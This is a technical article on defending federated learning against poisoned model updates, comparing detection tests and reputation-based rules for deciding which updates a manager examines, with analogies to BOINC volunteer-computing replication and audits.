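# Examining model updates at random according to the sender's reputation

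## Model updates, poisoning and the cost of examination

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the participants, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each participant trains a copy of the shared model on its own records and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. A model manager combines the updates and sends out the improved model for another round. Applications include text prediction on phone keyboards, speech recognition and video recommendation.

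The manager never sees the data behind an update and has no reason to trust every sender. It can examine an update before using it, but examination takes computing time, and a manager with thousands of senders may not have enough to examine them all, so it needs a rule for choosing. Under one family of rules, the manager examines updates at random, with a probability that depends on the sender's reputation, a number that summarises the results of earlier examinations of that sender's updates.

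### One round from the manager's side

Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems*, describe the round as follows. At the start of round *t* the manager holds the parameters θ(*t*−1), a long list of numbers. It picks some participants, usually at random and often only a small share of the total, and sends them these parameters. Participant *u* trains on its own data, arrives at parameters θ*u*, and returns the difference δ*u* = θ*u* − θ(*t*−1). The manager adds a weighted sum of the differences to the old model:

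θ(*t*) = θ(*t*−1) + Σ α*u* δ*u*

With *m* participants, the weight α*u* is typically 1/*m*, though many systems give more weight to participants with more data. Rounds continue until the model stops changing.

Participants in this procedure can send any list of numbers, and a weighted sum offers no protection against this. An attacker *a* can make the combined update equal exactly *T*, a vector of its choice, by subtracting the other participants' weighted updates from *T*, dividing the result by its own weight α*a*, and sending that. This requires knowing what the others are sending, which is generally unrealistic. Close to convergence, however, updates barely change between rounds, so the attacker can estimate the others' total by subtracting its own last contribution from the last change to the model.

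### What a bad update can do

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes Byzantine attacks, which prevent the model from converging, from poisoning attacks, which let it converge but make it misclassify inputs the attacker chooses. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) instead reserves "model poisoning" for attacks that degrade overall performance. Here, a poisoned or bad update is one that would do either kind of damage, even by accident, since a software bug or transmission error can produce an update as harmful as a malicious one. Targeted errors are harder to notice because the attacker tries to keep the model accurate on all other inputs.

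How much a single attacker can achieve depends on the number of participants. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten participants, one of whom tried to make the model read a 4 as a 7. The attacker multiplied its update by a factor between 2 and 12 to outweigh the others, but the attack had a marked effect only when the factor was at least ten, the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, of whom the manager sampled 1% in each round, a lone attacker had a weak effect that lasted only a few rounds after it was selected. When at least 10% of the participants colluded, the attack succeeded with a factor of only 2, which also made each attacker harder to detect.

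### Three ways to examine an update

The manager can compare an update with the others in its batch, measure how the update affects the model's performance on held-out data, or have the training repeated.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues use the comparison in their experiments, in the form of a distance test:

1. Collect a batch of *b* updates.
2. Average them parameter by parameter. The result is the batch's centroid, *C*.
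3. Compute each update's distance from *C*: the square root of the summed squared differences over all parameters.
4. Sort the distances and find the third quartile, the value that three quarters of them do not exceed.
5. Label an update bad if its distance is more than 1.5 times the third quartile.

If eight updates have distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 4.0, the third quartile is 1.55, midway between 1.5 and 1.6. The limit is 1.5 times that, or 2.325, and only the last update fails. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also mention the third quartile itself as a possible limit, but without the multiplier to allow for ordinary variation, about a quarter of every batch would fail even if every sender were honest.

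The test needs none of the manager's own data and only a few passes over each update. However, the centroid includes the bad updates, so colluding senders can pull it towards their own. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues found the distance test the worst of the four defences they tried when 20% of senders colluded. Replacing the average with a median makes the centroid harder to move.

The computation needed for such comparisons depends on how much of each update the manager reads and how many pairs it compares. *FedTrident* (2026) examines only the parameters of the model's output layer, so its computation grows with the number of participants times the size of that layer. Krum, a robust aggregation rule, compares every pair of updates in full, so its computation grows with the square of the number of participants times the size of the whole model.

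To test an update on held-out data, the manager builds the new model once with the update and once without it, and compares their accuracy or loss (the quantity that training minimises) on examples kept aside. The update fails if it makes the model worse by more than a set threshold. This test held up best among the single-update tests when 40% of the participants colluded. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues rate the computation it needs as high, against medium for update statistics such as distance, because the manager must evaluate a whole model for every update. The manager also needs suitable data, which it often lacks in federated learning. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) proposes that the participants run the test, since they do have data. Having everyone test every update would be too much work, so a small random group tests each one, and no participant tests its own.

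Full recomputation means repeating the sender's training from the same starting point on the same data and checking that it produces the same update. The manager cannot do this without the private data, so the check has to happen where the data are. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes a substitute called TrustFL. Participants train inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated environment that signs its output, and the server verifies the signatures of randomly chosen participants. Full recomputation requires as much computation as the original training. It establishes only that the sender trained as claimed, and faithful training on corrupted data still produces a bad update.

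### What the tests cost and how often they err

We can judge an examination by its miss rate, the chance that it passes a bad update, and its false-alarm rate, the chance that it rejects a good one. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) reports times that can be compared with both rates. Its system has no central manager, so small committees of participants, called validators, check one another's updates. The paper compares this system with two similar earlier ones, LBFL and VBFL, in a simulated network of 20 participants, four of them attackers, training an image classifier of about 1.66 million parameters on medical images. The rates in the table are averages over five attacks, with data spread unevenly among participants.

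| System | What a validator does with an update | Time per validator per round | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | Computes four layer sizes and one angle | 125 ms | 61% | 1% |
| LBFL | Retrains for one epoch on a reduced data set | 253 ms | 42% | 77% |
| VBFL | Retrains, then evaluates on a full validation set | 1,530 ms | 71% | 8% |

Local training took about 3.6 seconds per participant per round. The geometric check added about 3% to that time, and VBFL's check added more than 40%. The slowest check was not the most accurate. The rejection rates are for whole systems, since updates from suspended senders also counted as rejected. Abed and colleagues were also testing their own design against its rivals.

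The averages also combine very different results for crude and careful attacks. PoCQ missed only 9% of the updates whose signs the attacker had reversed, but it missed every update from an attack known as LIE, which shifts the average of the honest updates by an amount small enough to stay within their normal spread. The LIE updates were closer to the common direction than the honest ones were, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.69 against 0.23 (1 would mean the same direction), so a stricter limit on direction would have rejected honest updates first. Abed and colleagues let the attacker see the honest updates in full, more than their protocol would reveal. With four attackers, LIE did little harm to the model's accuracy.

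*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports how long a central server takes with and without testing every update. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a round took the server about 0.40 seconds without the test and 1.35 seconds with it. Nearly all the extra time went into an additional compression pass over each update, while comparing the results took less than 0.3 milliseconds. A manager that examined fewer updates would therefore save time roughly in proportion to the number it skipped.

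Whether a saving of this size matters depends on the test used to examine updates. Wang and colleagues argue that verifying every update uses energy and delays training, and that the designers of such defences seldom account for the server's limits. At the scale of these experiments, this is a minor problem for a distance test, which needs little enough computation to run on every update. It is a much greater problem for retraining or evaluation on held-out data, which need more computation as the model grows. The case for examining only some updates rests mainly on these computationally demanding tests.

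### Honest updates that look bad

Participants' data differ, which is often why they are involved. A hospital that treats mostly rare cases will compute an update unlike those of its peers, and a distance test cannot distinguish its honest update from an attack. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) say that where class proportions vary between participants, the manager often rejects honest outliers while accepting carefully made malicious updates. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues concede that most current detection methods, including their own distance test, are poorly suited to such data.

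Accuracy-based tests have the same problem when the examiner's own data are one-sided. Abed and colleagues found that, under uneven data, the published settings of LBFL and VBFL rejected almost every honest update, and the shared model stopped improving. They then loosened both systems to the most permissive setting at which training continued. With no attacker present, LBFL still rejected 81% of honest updates, and its model reached 71.0% accuracy, against 77.6% for plain averaging with no defence. VBFL rejected 10% and reached 76.9%. On this data set, the model therefore lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy when a tenth of the honest updates were rejected, but 6.6 points when about four fifths were.

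The damage can last beyond the round if verdicts feed into reputation, because an honest participant with unusual data then builds up a bad record. Across the five attacks, LBFL excluded honest participants at some point in 42 of 80 cases, VBFL in 25 and PoCQ in 4. Excluding a hospital also removes its data, which may include cases that no other participant can supply.

### Updates the manager cannot see

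All of these tests require the manager to read individual updates, which privacy protection may prevent. An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so many systems use secure aggregation, a set of cryptographic techniques that let the manager learn only the sum of the updates. The manager then cannot measure distances for individual updates, add or leave out a single one, or enter a verdict in a sender's record.

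Hidden updates can still be checked in a limited way. In Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo's *Armadillo* (2025), each participant supplies a zero-knowledge proof that its update stays within a set size. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A malicious participant can then distort the sum only by misreporting within the permitted range, but this can still do harm. For example, reversing the sign of an update does not change its size, so this attack would pass the check. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) instead evaluates only the combined model and adjusts participants' reputations based on the losses they report on it.

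Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues keep the updates readable but hide who computed them. In their co-utility protocol, the participant that computed an update (the generator) passes it to others, and one of them (the submitter) hands it to the manager. The manager can still examine the update, but sees the submitter's reputation rather than the generator's.

### What a manager trades

Every policy for choosing which updates to examine trades off three quantities. Examination cost is the computation used for tests. Bad-update acceptance is the number or share of poisoned updates that enter the model. Good-update loss is the number or share of sound updates that the manager discards, either without examining them or after a false alarm.

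The manager relies mainly on reputation to balance the risk of poisoning against the cost of examination, because reputation is available before any test. Systems compute it in many ways, such as from past test performance or from the similarity between a participant's updates and those of others. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1 and start newcomers at 0, whereas Abed and colleagues start everyone at 0.5. The examination probability e(*g*) is the chance that the manager examines an update whose sender has reputation *g*. If reputation depends only on examination verdicts, an unexamined update does not change its sender's reputation.

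A policy must also settle what happens to the updates left unexamined. Under discard by default the manager throws them away, and under accept by default it uses them. Suppose that *B* bad and *G* good updates arrive, that the manager examines each with the same probability *e*, and that the test has miss rate μ and false-alarm rate φ. The expected results are:

| | Bad updates accepted | Good updates lost |
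|---|---|---|
| Discard by default | *B* · *e* · μ | *G* · (1 − *e* + *e* · φ) |
| Accept by default | *B* · (1 − *e* + *e* · μ) | *G* · *e* · φ |

Suppose the manager receives 50 bad and 950 good updates and examines each with probability 0.2. Examination misses 10% of the bad updates it checks and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The manager performs about 200 examinations whether it discards or accepts the unexamined updates. If it discards them, one bad update gets in and about 770 good ones are lost. If it accepts them, 41 bad updates get in and about ten good ones are lost.

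The default for unexamined updates also determines which senders the manager should examine. If the manager discards unexamined updates, a sound update can enter the model only if it is examined. The manager should therefore examine senders with high reputations, whose updates are more likely to be sound. If the manager accepts unexamined updates, a sound update enters the model either way, and an examination helps only when it catches a bad one. In that case, the manager should examine senders with low reputations.

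## Examining reputable senders first and discarding the rest unseen

In the co-utility protocol that Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues proposed, the manager discards some updates without examining them and examines all the others. An update is more likely to be examined if its submitter has a good reputation, but no reputation is good enough for an update to be accepted unexamined. The rule and the simulations behind it date from the version they posted in August 2021, before publication in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal*.

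### The examination probability

When a submitter with reputation *g* hands in an update, the manager discards it unseen with probability

*p*₀ · (1 − min(*g*/*T*, 1))

The manager examines whatever it does not discard, so the examination probability is

e(*g*) = 1 − *p*₀ · (1 − min(*g*/*T*, 1))

The fraction *g*/*T* is the submitter's reputation *g* divided by a threshold *T*, and the minimum caps it at 1. At reputation 0, the submitter's update has probability *p*₀ of being discarded unseen. This probability falls linearly as reputation rises and reaches zero at *T*. If *p*₀ and *T* are both 0.5, the formula reduces to e(*g*) = 0.5 + *g* for reputations up to 0.5, and to 1 above that. The table compares this setting with two others.

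| Reputation *g* | e(*g*) with *p*₀ = 0.5, *T* = 0.5 | e(*g*) with *p*₀ = 1, *T* = 0.5 | e(*g*) with *p*₀ = 0.5, *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The parameter *p*₀ controls how harshly the manager treats submitters with no reputation. A value of 0 switches the rule off. A value of 1 makes the manager discard all their updates unseen, which cannot work at the start because everyone begins at reputation 0 and nobody could ever earn more. The threshold *T* controls how many participants the rule affects. At *T* = 0.5, a submitter with half the maximum reputation has no updates discarded under this rule, while at *T* = 1 the manager discards some updates from everyone below the maximum.

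The manager applies the rule before it does anything else with an update. Updates arrive encrypted, so the manager avoids both decrypting and examining the ones it discards. It decrypts the remaining updates, checks that none is a copy of an earlier one, and waits until it has a batch of *b*. It then examines the batch, for example with the distance test, and changes the model using the updates that pass.

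The manager examines *b* updates for each change of the model, however many it throws away, because *b* counts only the updates that survive the discard. If it discards a fraction *d* of arrivals, it must receive *b*/(1 − *d*) updates to fill a batch. The rule thus saves computation per update received, but the computation participants spend training updates that nobody uses offsets part of the saving.

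### Why the formula uses the submitter's reputation

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues separate an update's submitter from its generator to protect privacy. They point out that all attacks that infer private data from updates must link successive updates from the same participant. In one such attack, a curious manager trains a generative network on a victim's updates until the network can re-create the victim's data. If updates reach the manager through other participants, the manager cannot tell which ones came from the same participant.

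An update travels to the manager as follows:

1. The generator encrypts the update together with a random number, so that only the manager can read it. It attaches a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents, signs the package and passes it to another participant.
2. The recipient compares the generator's reputation with its own. If the generator's is too far below, the recipient discards the update.
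3. Otherwise the recipient decides at random. With probability 1 − *p* it submits the update to the manager under its own signature. With probability *p* it passes the update to a further participant, which repeats steps 2 and 3.
4. The manager receives the update and applies the discard rule to the reputation of whoever submitted it.

If nobody refuses, an update passes through 1/(1 − *p*) intermediaries on average, or two when *p* is 0.5.

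Step 2 stops bad senders from hiding behind good ones. Without it, a generator at reputation 0 could give its updates to the most reputable participant available, and the manager would examine them all. A recipient with reputation *g*₂ therefore discards an update from a sender with reputation *g*₁ if

*g*₁ < min(*g*₂, *T*) − α

where α is a tolerance. Take *T* = 0.5 and α = 0.1. A generator at reputation 0 can pass updates only to recipients at 0.1 or below. A generator at 0.4 can use anyone, because the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4. It can pick a recipient at *T* or above, and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as the rational choice, since the manager never discards what such a participant submits. For a generator, then, the risk of an unseen discard ends at *T* − α, a little earlier than the formula alone suggests.

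A large tolerance α weakens the rule, and once α is as large as *T*, no recipient refuses anyone. Even a small tolerance leaves a gap, because each recipient compares its reputation only with that of the participant directly before it. An update can therefore pass to a recipient whose reputation is up to α higher at each step. In the example, an update from a generator at 0 could pass through recipients at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With *p* = 0.5 and *p*₀ = 0.5, the chance that the manager discards it would fall from 50% to about 31%. This works only if some participants have middling reputations. If nearly everyone is either near the top or near zero, a bad sender can reach the manager only through others near zero.

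### How participants gain and lose reputation

After each batch, the manager publishes the fingerprints of the good updates and a quantity δ = 1/*b*. Every good update earns its generator δ/2, and the first participant to accept it for forwarding earns another δ/2. The second reward gives participants a reason to forward each other's updates. The generator of a bad update loses δ. The manager knows only who submitted the update, so it starts the punishment procedure with the submitter. Each hand-over carries a signature that names the recipient, so participants have evidence of where an update came from. The balance of rewards and punishments determines how many bad updates a sender can mix with good ones and still keep its standing.

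Other participants, called accountability managers, keep the reputation records. Each participant has several managers, typically an odd number of at least three, assigned by a hash of its pseudonym. Participants therefore cannot choose a friendly manager, and one dishonest manager cannot easily alter a reputation alone.

Reputations can fall below 0 or rise above 1 during an epoch, the period between two changes of the model. The accountability managers normalise them at the end of each epoch. They reset negative values to 0 and then, if any reputation exceeds 1, divide all reputations by the largest. For example, reputations of −0.05, 0.60 and 1.20 would become 0, 0.50 and 1.

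Normalisation turns reputation into a comparison with the best participant. Suppose the best participant stands at 1 and gains *m* in every epoch, while another gains *a* on average. The second participant's reputation settles where one epoch leaves it unchanged:

*g* = (*g* + *a*)/(1 + *m*), which gives *g* = *a*/*m*

If a participant earns half as much as the best one, its reputation settles at 0.5, whatever it earned long ago. If it stops contributing, its reputation falls towards 0. With a batch of 100, δ is 0.01, and if the best participant gains that much per epoch, an idle participant's reputation falls from 1 to below 0.5 in 70 epochs. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues value this effect because it discourages free-riding, in which a participant builds up a reputation and then keeps benefiting from it without contributing.

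A drawback of resetting negative values is that it erases accumulated penalties. A participant that has sent a hundred bad updates ends the epoch no lower than one whose first update was bad, and both start to rise again with their next good update.

### The case for discarding unseen

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues want a protocol that everyone follows out of self-interest, a property they call co-utility. It requires that nobody gains by deviating, that everyone does better by taking part than by staying out, and that no other protocol would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. These conditions apply to the manager too, so it needs its own reasons to discard updates. They argue that discarding updates reduces the manager's computation, gives participants a reason to earn reputation, and loses few good updates.

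The computation the manager saves depends on who sends the updates. The share of examinations saved is the average of *p*₀ · (1 − min(*g*/*T*, 1)) over all submissions, so it cannot exceed *p*₀ times the share of submissions from senders with reputations below *T*. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues assume that most participants want a good model. If the participants behind more than half of the submissions have reached *T* and *p*₀ is 0.5, the manager saves less than a quarter of its examinations. To save more, it needs a larger *p*₀, a higher threshold or a population in which most senders have poor records.

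The argument about motives is stronger. If the manager treated all updates alike, participants would have no reason to protect their reputations. Under the rule, a reputable participant gets more of its updates into the model and can stay anonymous more easily because it has more forwarders to choose from. These benefits should matter to participants who want the model to reflect their own data. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also allow for a malicious minority that does not respond to such incentives. The rule can only limit how many of the minority's updates reach the test, which must catch the ones that do.

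The claim that few good updates are lost depends on low reputation being a reliable sign of bad updates. It is unreliable for newcomers, who start at 0 however good their data, and for honest participants whose unusual data make them fail the test. If the test had the 81% false-alarm rate that LBFL showed without attackers, an honest generator would receive 19 rewards of δ/2 and 81 punishments of δ for every 100 examined updates. The rewards for forwarding would fall far short of the difference, so honest reputations would stay close to 0. With *p*₀ = 0.5, the manager would then discard about half of the honest updates unseen and reject 81% of the rest, so fewer than one in ten would enter the model.

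### What the simulations found

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues ran two simulations of the protocol, each with 100 participants who started at reputation 0, over 500 epochs. The correlation between a participant's reputation and its good conduct was 0.977 in one simulation and 0.998 in the other, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

The bookkeeping should produce correlations this high when the verdicts are right. Replacing one bad update with a good one raises a generator's earnings by 1.5δ, so average earnings rise linearly with the share of good updates. Through normalisation, the reputation at which a participant settles also rises linearly, as long as that reputation stays above 0 and forwarding income is similar for everyone. The simulations confirm that forwarding and random discards do not disturb this relation much, but they cannot show that a real test would give verdicts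 accurate enough to maintain it.

Two participants changed their behaviour at epoch 100, and their reputations settled near epochs 260 and 360, so they still partly reflected the earlier behaviour for about 160 and 260 epochs. Normalisation should produce delays of about this length. If the best participant gains 0.01 per epoch, the gap between a reputation and its new level halves roughly every 70 epochs, leaving about a fifth of the gap after 160 epochs and 8% after 260.

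The delay affects the two kinds of switch differently. When a reputable participant starts sending bad updates, the manager goes on examining nearly all of them because the participant's reputation is still high. This wastes computation, but a bad update gets in only if the test misses it. When a disreputable participant reforms, the manager keeps discarding some of its good updates until its submitters reach *T*. That can happen well before its reputation settles, so the losses may end sooner than the figures of 260 and 360 suggest.

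In the second simulation, ten of the 100 participants sent bad updates 80% of the time. The manager discarded 2,831 of 50,000 updates unseen, and once the system had settled, about 80% of the discarded updates were bad.

Discarding updates unseen therefore saved 5.7% of examinations. At the CIFAR-10 timings reported in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, that would shorten a server round by about 0.05 seconds. A manager with a slower test would save more time but still have to perform 94 of every 100 examinations.

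### Which updates the manager threw away

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues do not divide the 2,831 discarded updates into good and bad, but the simulation's settings allow an estimate. The 100 participants sent 50,000 updates over 500 epochs, or one each per epoch. The ten bad participants therefore sent 5,000, of which about 4,000 were bad and 1,000 good. If their reputations stayed near 0 and *p*₀ was 0.5, the manager would have discarded half of what they sent, or about 2,000 bad updates and 500 good ones, which is most of the 2,831.

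The reconstruction also explains the 80% figure. The manager decides whether to discard an update before opening it, with a probability that depends only on the sender, so it discards a bad sender's good and bad updates at the same rate. If 80% of the updates from a group of senders are bad, 80% of the updates discarded from that group will be bad. If the senders had sent bad updates half the time and still had reputations near 0, the figure would have been 50%.

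Reputation helped the manager choose among senders. If the other 90 participants sent only good updates, 8% of all updates were bad, so 8% of randomly discarded updates would have been bad too. Once the system settled, 80% of the updates the rule discarded were bad, ten times the random rate. The manager saved five examinations for every good update it lost from the bad senders. When it discards an update from an honest newcomer, it saves one examination and loses one good update.

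All 100 participants in this simulation started with a reputation of 0, so honest newcomers were numerous. The 90 others must also have lost updates while they climbed to *T*, but the first reconstruction leaves only 331 discards for them, which is probably too few. If δ was 0.01, *p*₀ and *T* were both 0.5, and participants submitted through others with reputations like their own, the climb would have taken about 70 epochs. Each participant would have lost about 19 updates in that time, or about 1,700 for all 90. Participants who found more reputable submitters would have lost fewer, and a rough lower estimate of the total is 900.

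The total number of discarded updates is fixed at 2,831, so if more of them came from honest participants, fewer came from bad ones. The table compares the first reconstruction with the two estimates. All three columns are reconstructions, and only their total comes from the simulation.

| Updates discarded unseen | Bad senders lose half their updates | Honest participants lose 900 | Honest participants lose 1,700 |
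|---|---|---|---|
| Bad updates from the ten bad senders | 2,000 | about 1,540 | about 900 |
| Good updates from the ten bad senders | 500 | about 390 | about 230 |
| Good updates from the other 90 | 331 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Share of bad senders' updates discarded | 50% | 39% | 23% |
| Share of all discards that were bad | 71% | 55% | 32% |

The figure of 2,000 bad updates is therefore better read as an upper limit. If the honest participants lost 1,700 updates during the climb, the rule discarded about two good updates for every bad one over the whole run, even though four in five discards were bad once the system had settled. The lower discard rates for bad senders in the last two columns are plausible, because the tolerance α lets a sender at 0 use a slightly more reputable submitter. The start-up loss occurs once, so it would matter less in a run of several thousand epochs, but more in a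 system that participants keep joining.

### What discarding adds to the test

Every update must pass the test to enter the model, so the test provides most of the protection. In the first reconstruction, 2,000 of the 4,000 bad updates are discarded before reaching the test. A perfect test would have caught those 2,000 anyway, so the discards would keep no poison out of the model and would lose 500 good updates. If the test missed 10% of bad updates and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones, the discards would keep out 200 bad updates that would otherwise have entered, along with about 475 good ones.

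Discarding updates unseen helps least when the test is weakest. A weaker test would let more of the discarded updates through if they were examined, but reputation depends on the same test's verdicts. At PoCQ's average miss rate of 61% and false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 examined updates from a sender whose updates are 80% bad would produce about 69 good verdicts and 31 bad ones, so the sender would gain about 34δ and lose about 31δ. With what it also earned by forwarding, its reputation would rise clearly above 0, and the manager would discard fewer of its updates.

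Discarding does lower the share of bad updates in the batch the manager examines, a benefit that the simulations could not measure. In the settled system, 100 arriving updates include eight bad ones, and the manager discards on average four of these and one good update, so the examined batch is about 4% bad instead of 8%. With fewer bad updates pulling the centroid towards them, a distance test could become more accurate, particularly if the bad senders collude.

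The simulations could not measure this effect because they simulated the whole protocol, including the verdicts, without training a model. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues report no model accuracy for these runs. The harm to the model from losing a thousand good updates and the benefit from excluding bad ones remain unknown, and would depend on whose updates were lost.

Later work on reputation has included real training, though with different rules. *RepuNet* (2025) describes a system for decentralised federated learning, in which participants combine each other's updates without a central manager. The system weights updates by reputation, so participants with poor records have less influence on the combined model. Its tests used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with up to 25 participants whose data differed. The system's F1 score for detecting malicious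 participants, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of culprits found, was above 95% on MNIST but only about 76% on CIFAR-10. The size of this drop suggests how much real verdicts can differ from simulated ones.

In *Secure, accurate and privacy-aware fully decentralized learning via co-utility* (2023), Manjón, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues applied their approach to learning without a central manager. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) also uses reputation as an incentive, adding a bonus to participants' payoffs that increases with their accumulated score.

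### A cut-off based on past offenders

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also propose a stricter rule. The manager would track the average reputation of participants who had sent bad updates, and reject any update from a participant whose reputation was below that average without examining it.

In a population like that of the second simulation, this method could let the manager skip roughly twice as many examinations. Once the system has settled, the bad senders have reputations near 0 and nearly everyone else is far above them. A cut-off just above the bad senders would remove up to 10% of all updates from examination, compared with about 5% when the manager discards half of the bad senders' updates. It would stop all of their bad updates but also discard all of their good ones.

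Where reputations are more spread out, the cut-off can rise by itself. Suppose the manager has found one bad update from each of four senders, whose reputations are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is 0.2, so the manager stops examining updates from the first two senders. The next bad update from the sender at 0.5 raises the average to 0.26, which excludes the sender at 0.2 as well. From then on, only senders above the cut-off can add to the record of offences, and each new offence moves the average closer to 0.5. The manager also discards every update from honest participants below the cut-off.

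The manager could limit this by averaging over recent offences only, or by continuing to examine a few updates from below the cut-off, as the original rule does when *p*₀ is less than 1. With *p*₀ = 0.5, the manager still examines half of the updates from a submitter at reputation 0, and good ones improve the generator's record. Under a strict cut-off above 0, newcomers and the worst offenders would both start at 0 and could earn reputation only by forwarding others' updates or by finding a submitter above the cut-off that would accept their own.

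## Accepting by default and checking at random

The manager can instead accept updates by default and examine a random share of them, checking trusted senders less often than others. An honest newcomer can then contribute from its first round, but if the manager examines few updates and only rejects the bad ones it finds, most bad updates get in. Random checks become useful when the manager also acts against the sender of a bad update, for example by excluding that sender or checking its later updates more closely, because one check then protects many later rounds.

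### Replicating jobs in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing has used this policy on a large scale. People lend the idle time of their home computers to scientific projects, and each project's server sends jobs to these untrusted machines and collects the results. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) describes the software behind most of these projects, which had about 700,000 active devices at the time. Some results are wrong because of faulty hardware, and others because a volunteer faked the work.

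BOINC checks results by replication. The server gives the same job to two unrelated computers and accepts the outputs if they agree. If they differ, it sends the job to more computers, one at a time, until enough outputs agree or it reaches a limit on the number of copies. Replicating every job at least halves the available computing power.

A refinement called adaptive replication avoids most of that repeated work. For each computer, the server counts the consecutive jobs, *N*, that replication has validated. It keeps separate counts for different versions of a program, because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but unreliable on its graphics card. Until *N* passes a threshold, the server replicates every job. After that, the chance that it replicates a job falls towards zero as *N* grows.

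The count rises only when the server replicates a job, so a computer needs a long record to escape most checks. Anderson gives no formula for the decline, but suppose the chance of replication is 1/*N* once *N* reaches 10. A computer with a count of 50 then completes about 50 jobs before the next check raises its count to 51. To get from 10 to 100, it must pass 90 checks spread over about 4,900 jobs, so the server replicates fewer than 2% of them. The chance never reaches zero and stays constant between checks, so the server will eventually catch a computer that starts returning wrong results.

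Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, report how much computing power the SETI@home project saved by replicating fewer jobs. The project used more than 100,000 home computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. At first, replication took up 50% of its computing power. The project then gradually exempted computers that had returned several verified results in a row, although it still sent them some replicated jobs at random. A computer that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had again returned a number of valid results. The overhead of replication fell to a few percent.

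It is less clear how many wrong results the project accepted in exchange. Anderson writes that adaptive replication can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious, but gives no measured rate.

Replication also requires a rule for when two results agree. Different processors round numbers differently, and the differences accumulate over a long calculation. SETI@home therefore treated two results as equal if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz and quantities such as signal power were within 1%. In many physical simulations, small differences grow too large for any such tolerance, so BOINC can restrict the copies of a job to computers with similar hardware and software. A manager that repeats a participant's training has the same choice. It can allow a tolerance, within which an attacker can hide small changes, or it can control the hardware.

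### An audit probability that follows the cheats' reputation

BOINC sets the chance of a check separately for each computer. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) instead uses reputations to set one probability of checking for a whole group. In each round of its model, a master, acting as the manager, sends the same task to all the workers in a fixed group. Altruistic workers always return the right answer and malicious workers always return a wrong one. Rational workers learn from their payments whether honesty or cheating serves them better. All the workers who cheat in a round give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote.

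The master audits the answers with probability *p*ₐ. An audit means computing the task itself, so it reveals exactly who cheated. If the master does not audit, it accepts the answer whose supporters have the most reputation in total, and pays those workers. Reputations and the audit probability change only after an audit, when the master adds this amount to *p*ₐ:

α*m* · (ρ*F*/ρ*W* − τ)

Here ρ*F* is the total reputation of the workers that the audit caught cheating and ρ*W* is that of all workers, so ρ*F*/ρ*W* is the cheaters' share of the total reputation. The tolerance τ, usually 0.5, is the share at which *p*ₐ stays the same, and the learning rate α*m* controls the size of the change. The master keeps *p*ₐ between a fixed positive minimum and 1.

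Suppose four of nine workers are malicious and five altruistic, the master starts with *p*ₐ = 0.5, and α*m* is 0.1. Honest workers have reputation 1 after the first audit, and each time the master catches a worker cheating, it halves that worker's reputation. The first audit leaves the cheats with 2/7 of the total reputation, so *p*ₐ falls by 0.021 to 0.479. Their share shrinks with every further audit, so the reduction per audit approaches 0.05. After 11 audits *p*ₐ is about 0.014. These audits take 54 rounds on average. The master audits less often as *p*ₐ falls, so the wait for the last audit accounts for 16 of those rounds.

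With eight malicious workers and one altruistic one, the malicious workers hold 80% of the total reputation after the first audit, and *p*ₐ rises. After four audits, each malicious worker's reputation has fallen to 1/16, so the eight have a combined reputation of 0.5. The altruistic worker still has a reputation of 1 and therefore wins every later vote.

Halving is one of four ways of computing reputation that Christoforou and colleagues compare. Two others are based on BOINC's rules. The Boinc type counts the audits that found the worker honest since it last cheated. The Legacy Boinc type tracks an error rate that starts at 0.1, falls by 5% with each such audit and rises by 0.1 with each detected lie. The table applies the four formulas to workers with different records, using *a* for the number of audits and *v* for the number that found the worker honest.

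| Reputation type | Honest in all 20 audits | Caught only in the tenth of 20 | Caught in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: (*v* + 1)/(*a* + 2) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Exponential: reputation halves with each detected lie | 1 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| Boinc: 0 until ten honest audits in a row, then 1 − 1/streak | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Legacy Boinc: 0 while the error rate exceeds 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

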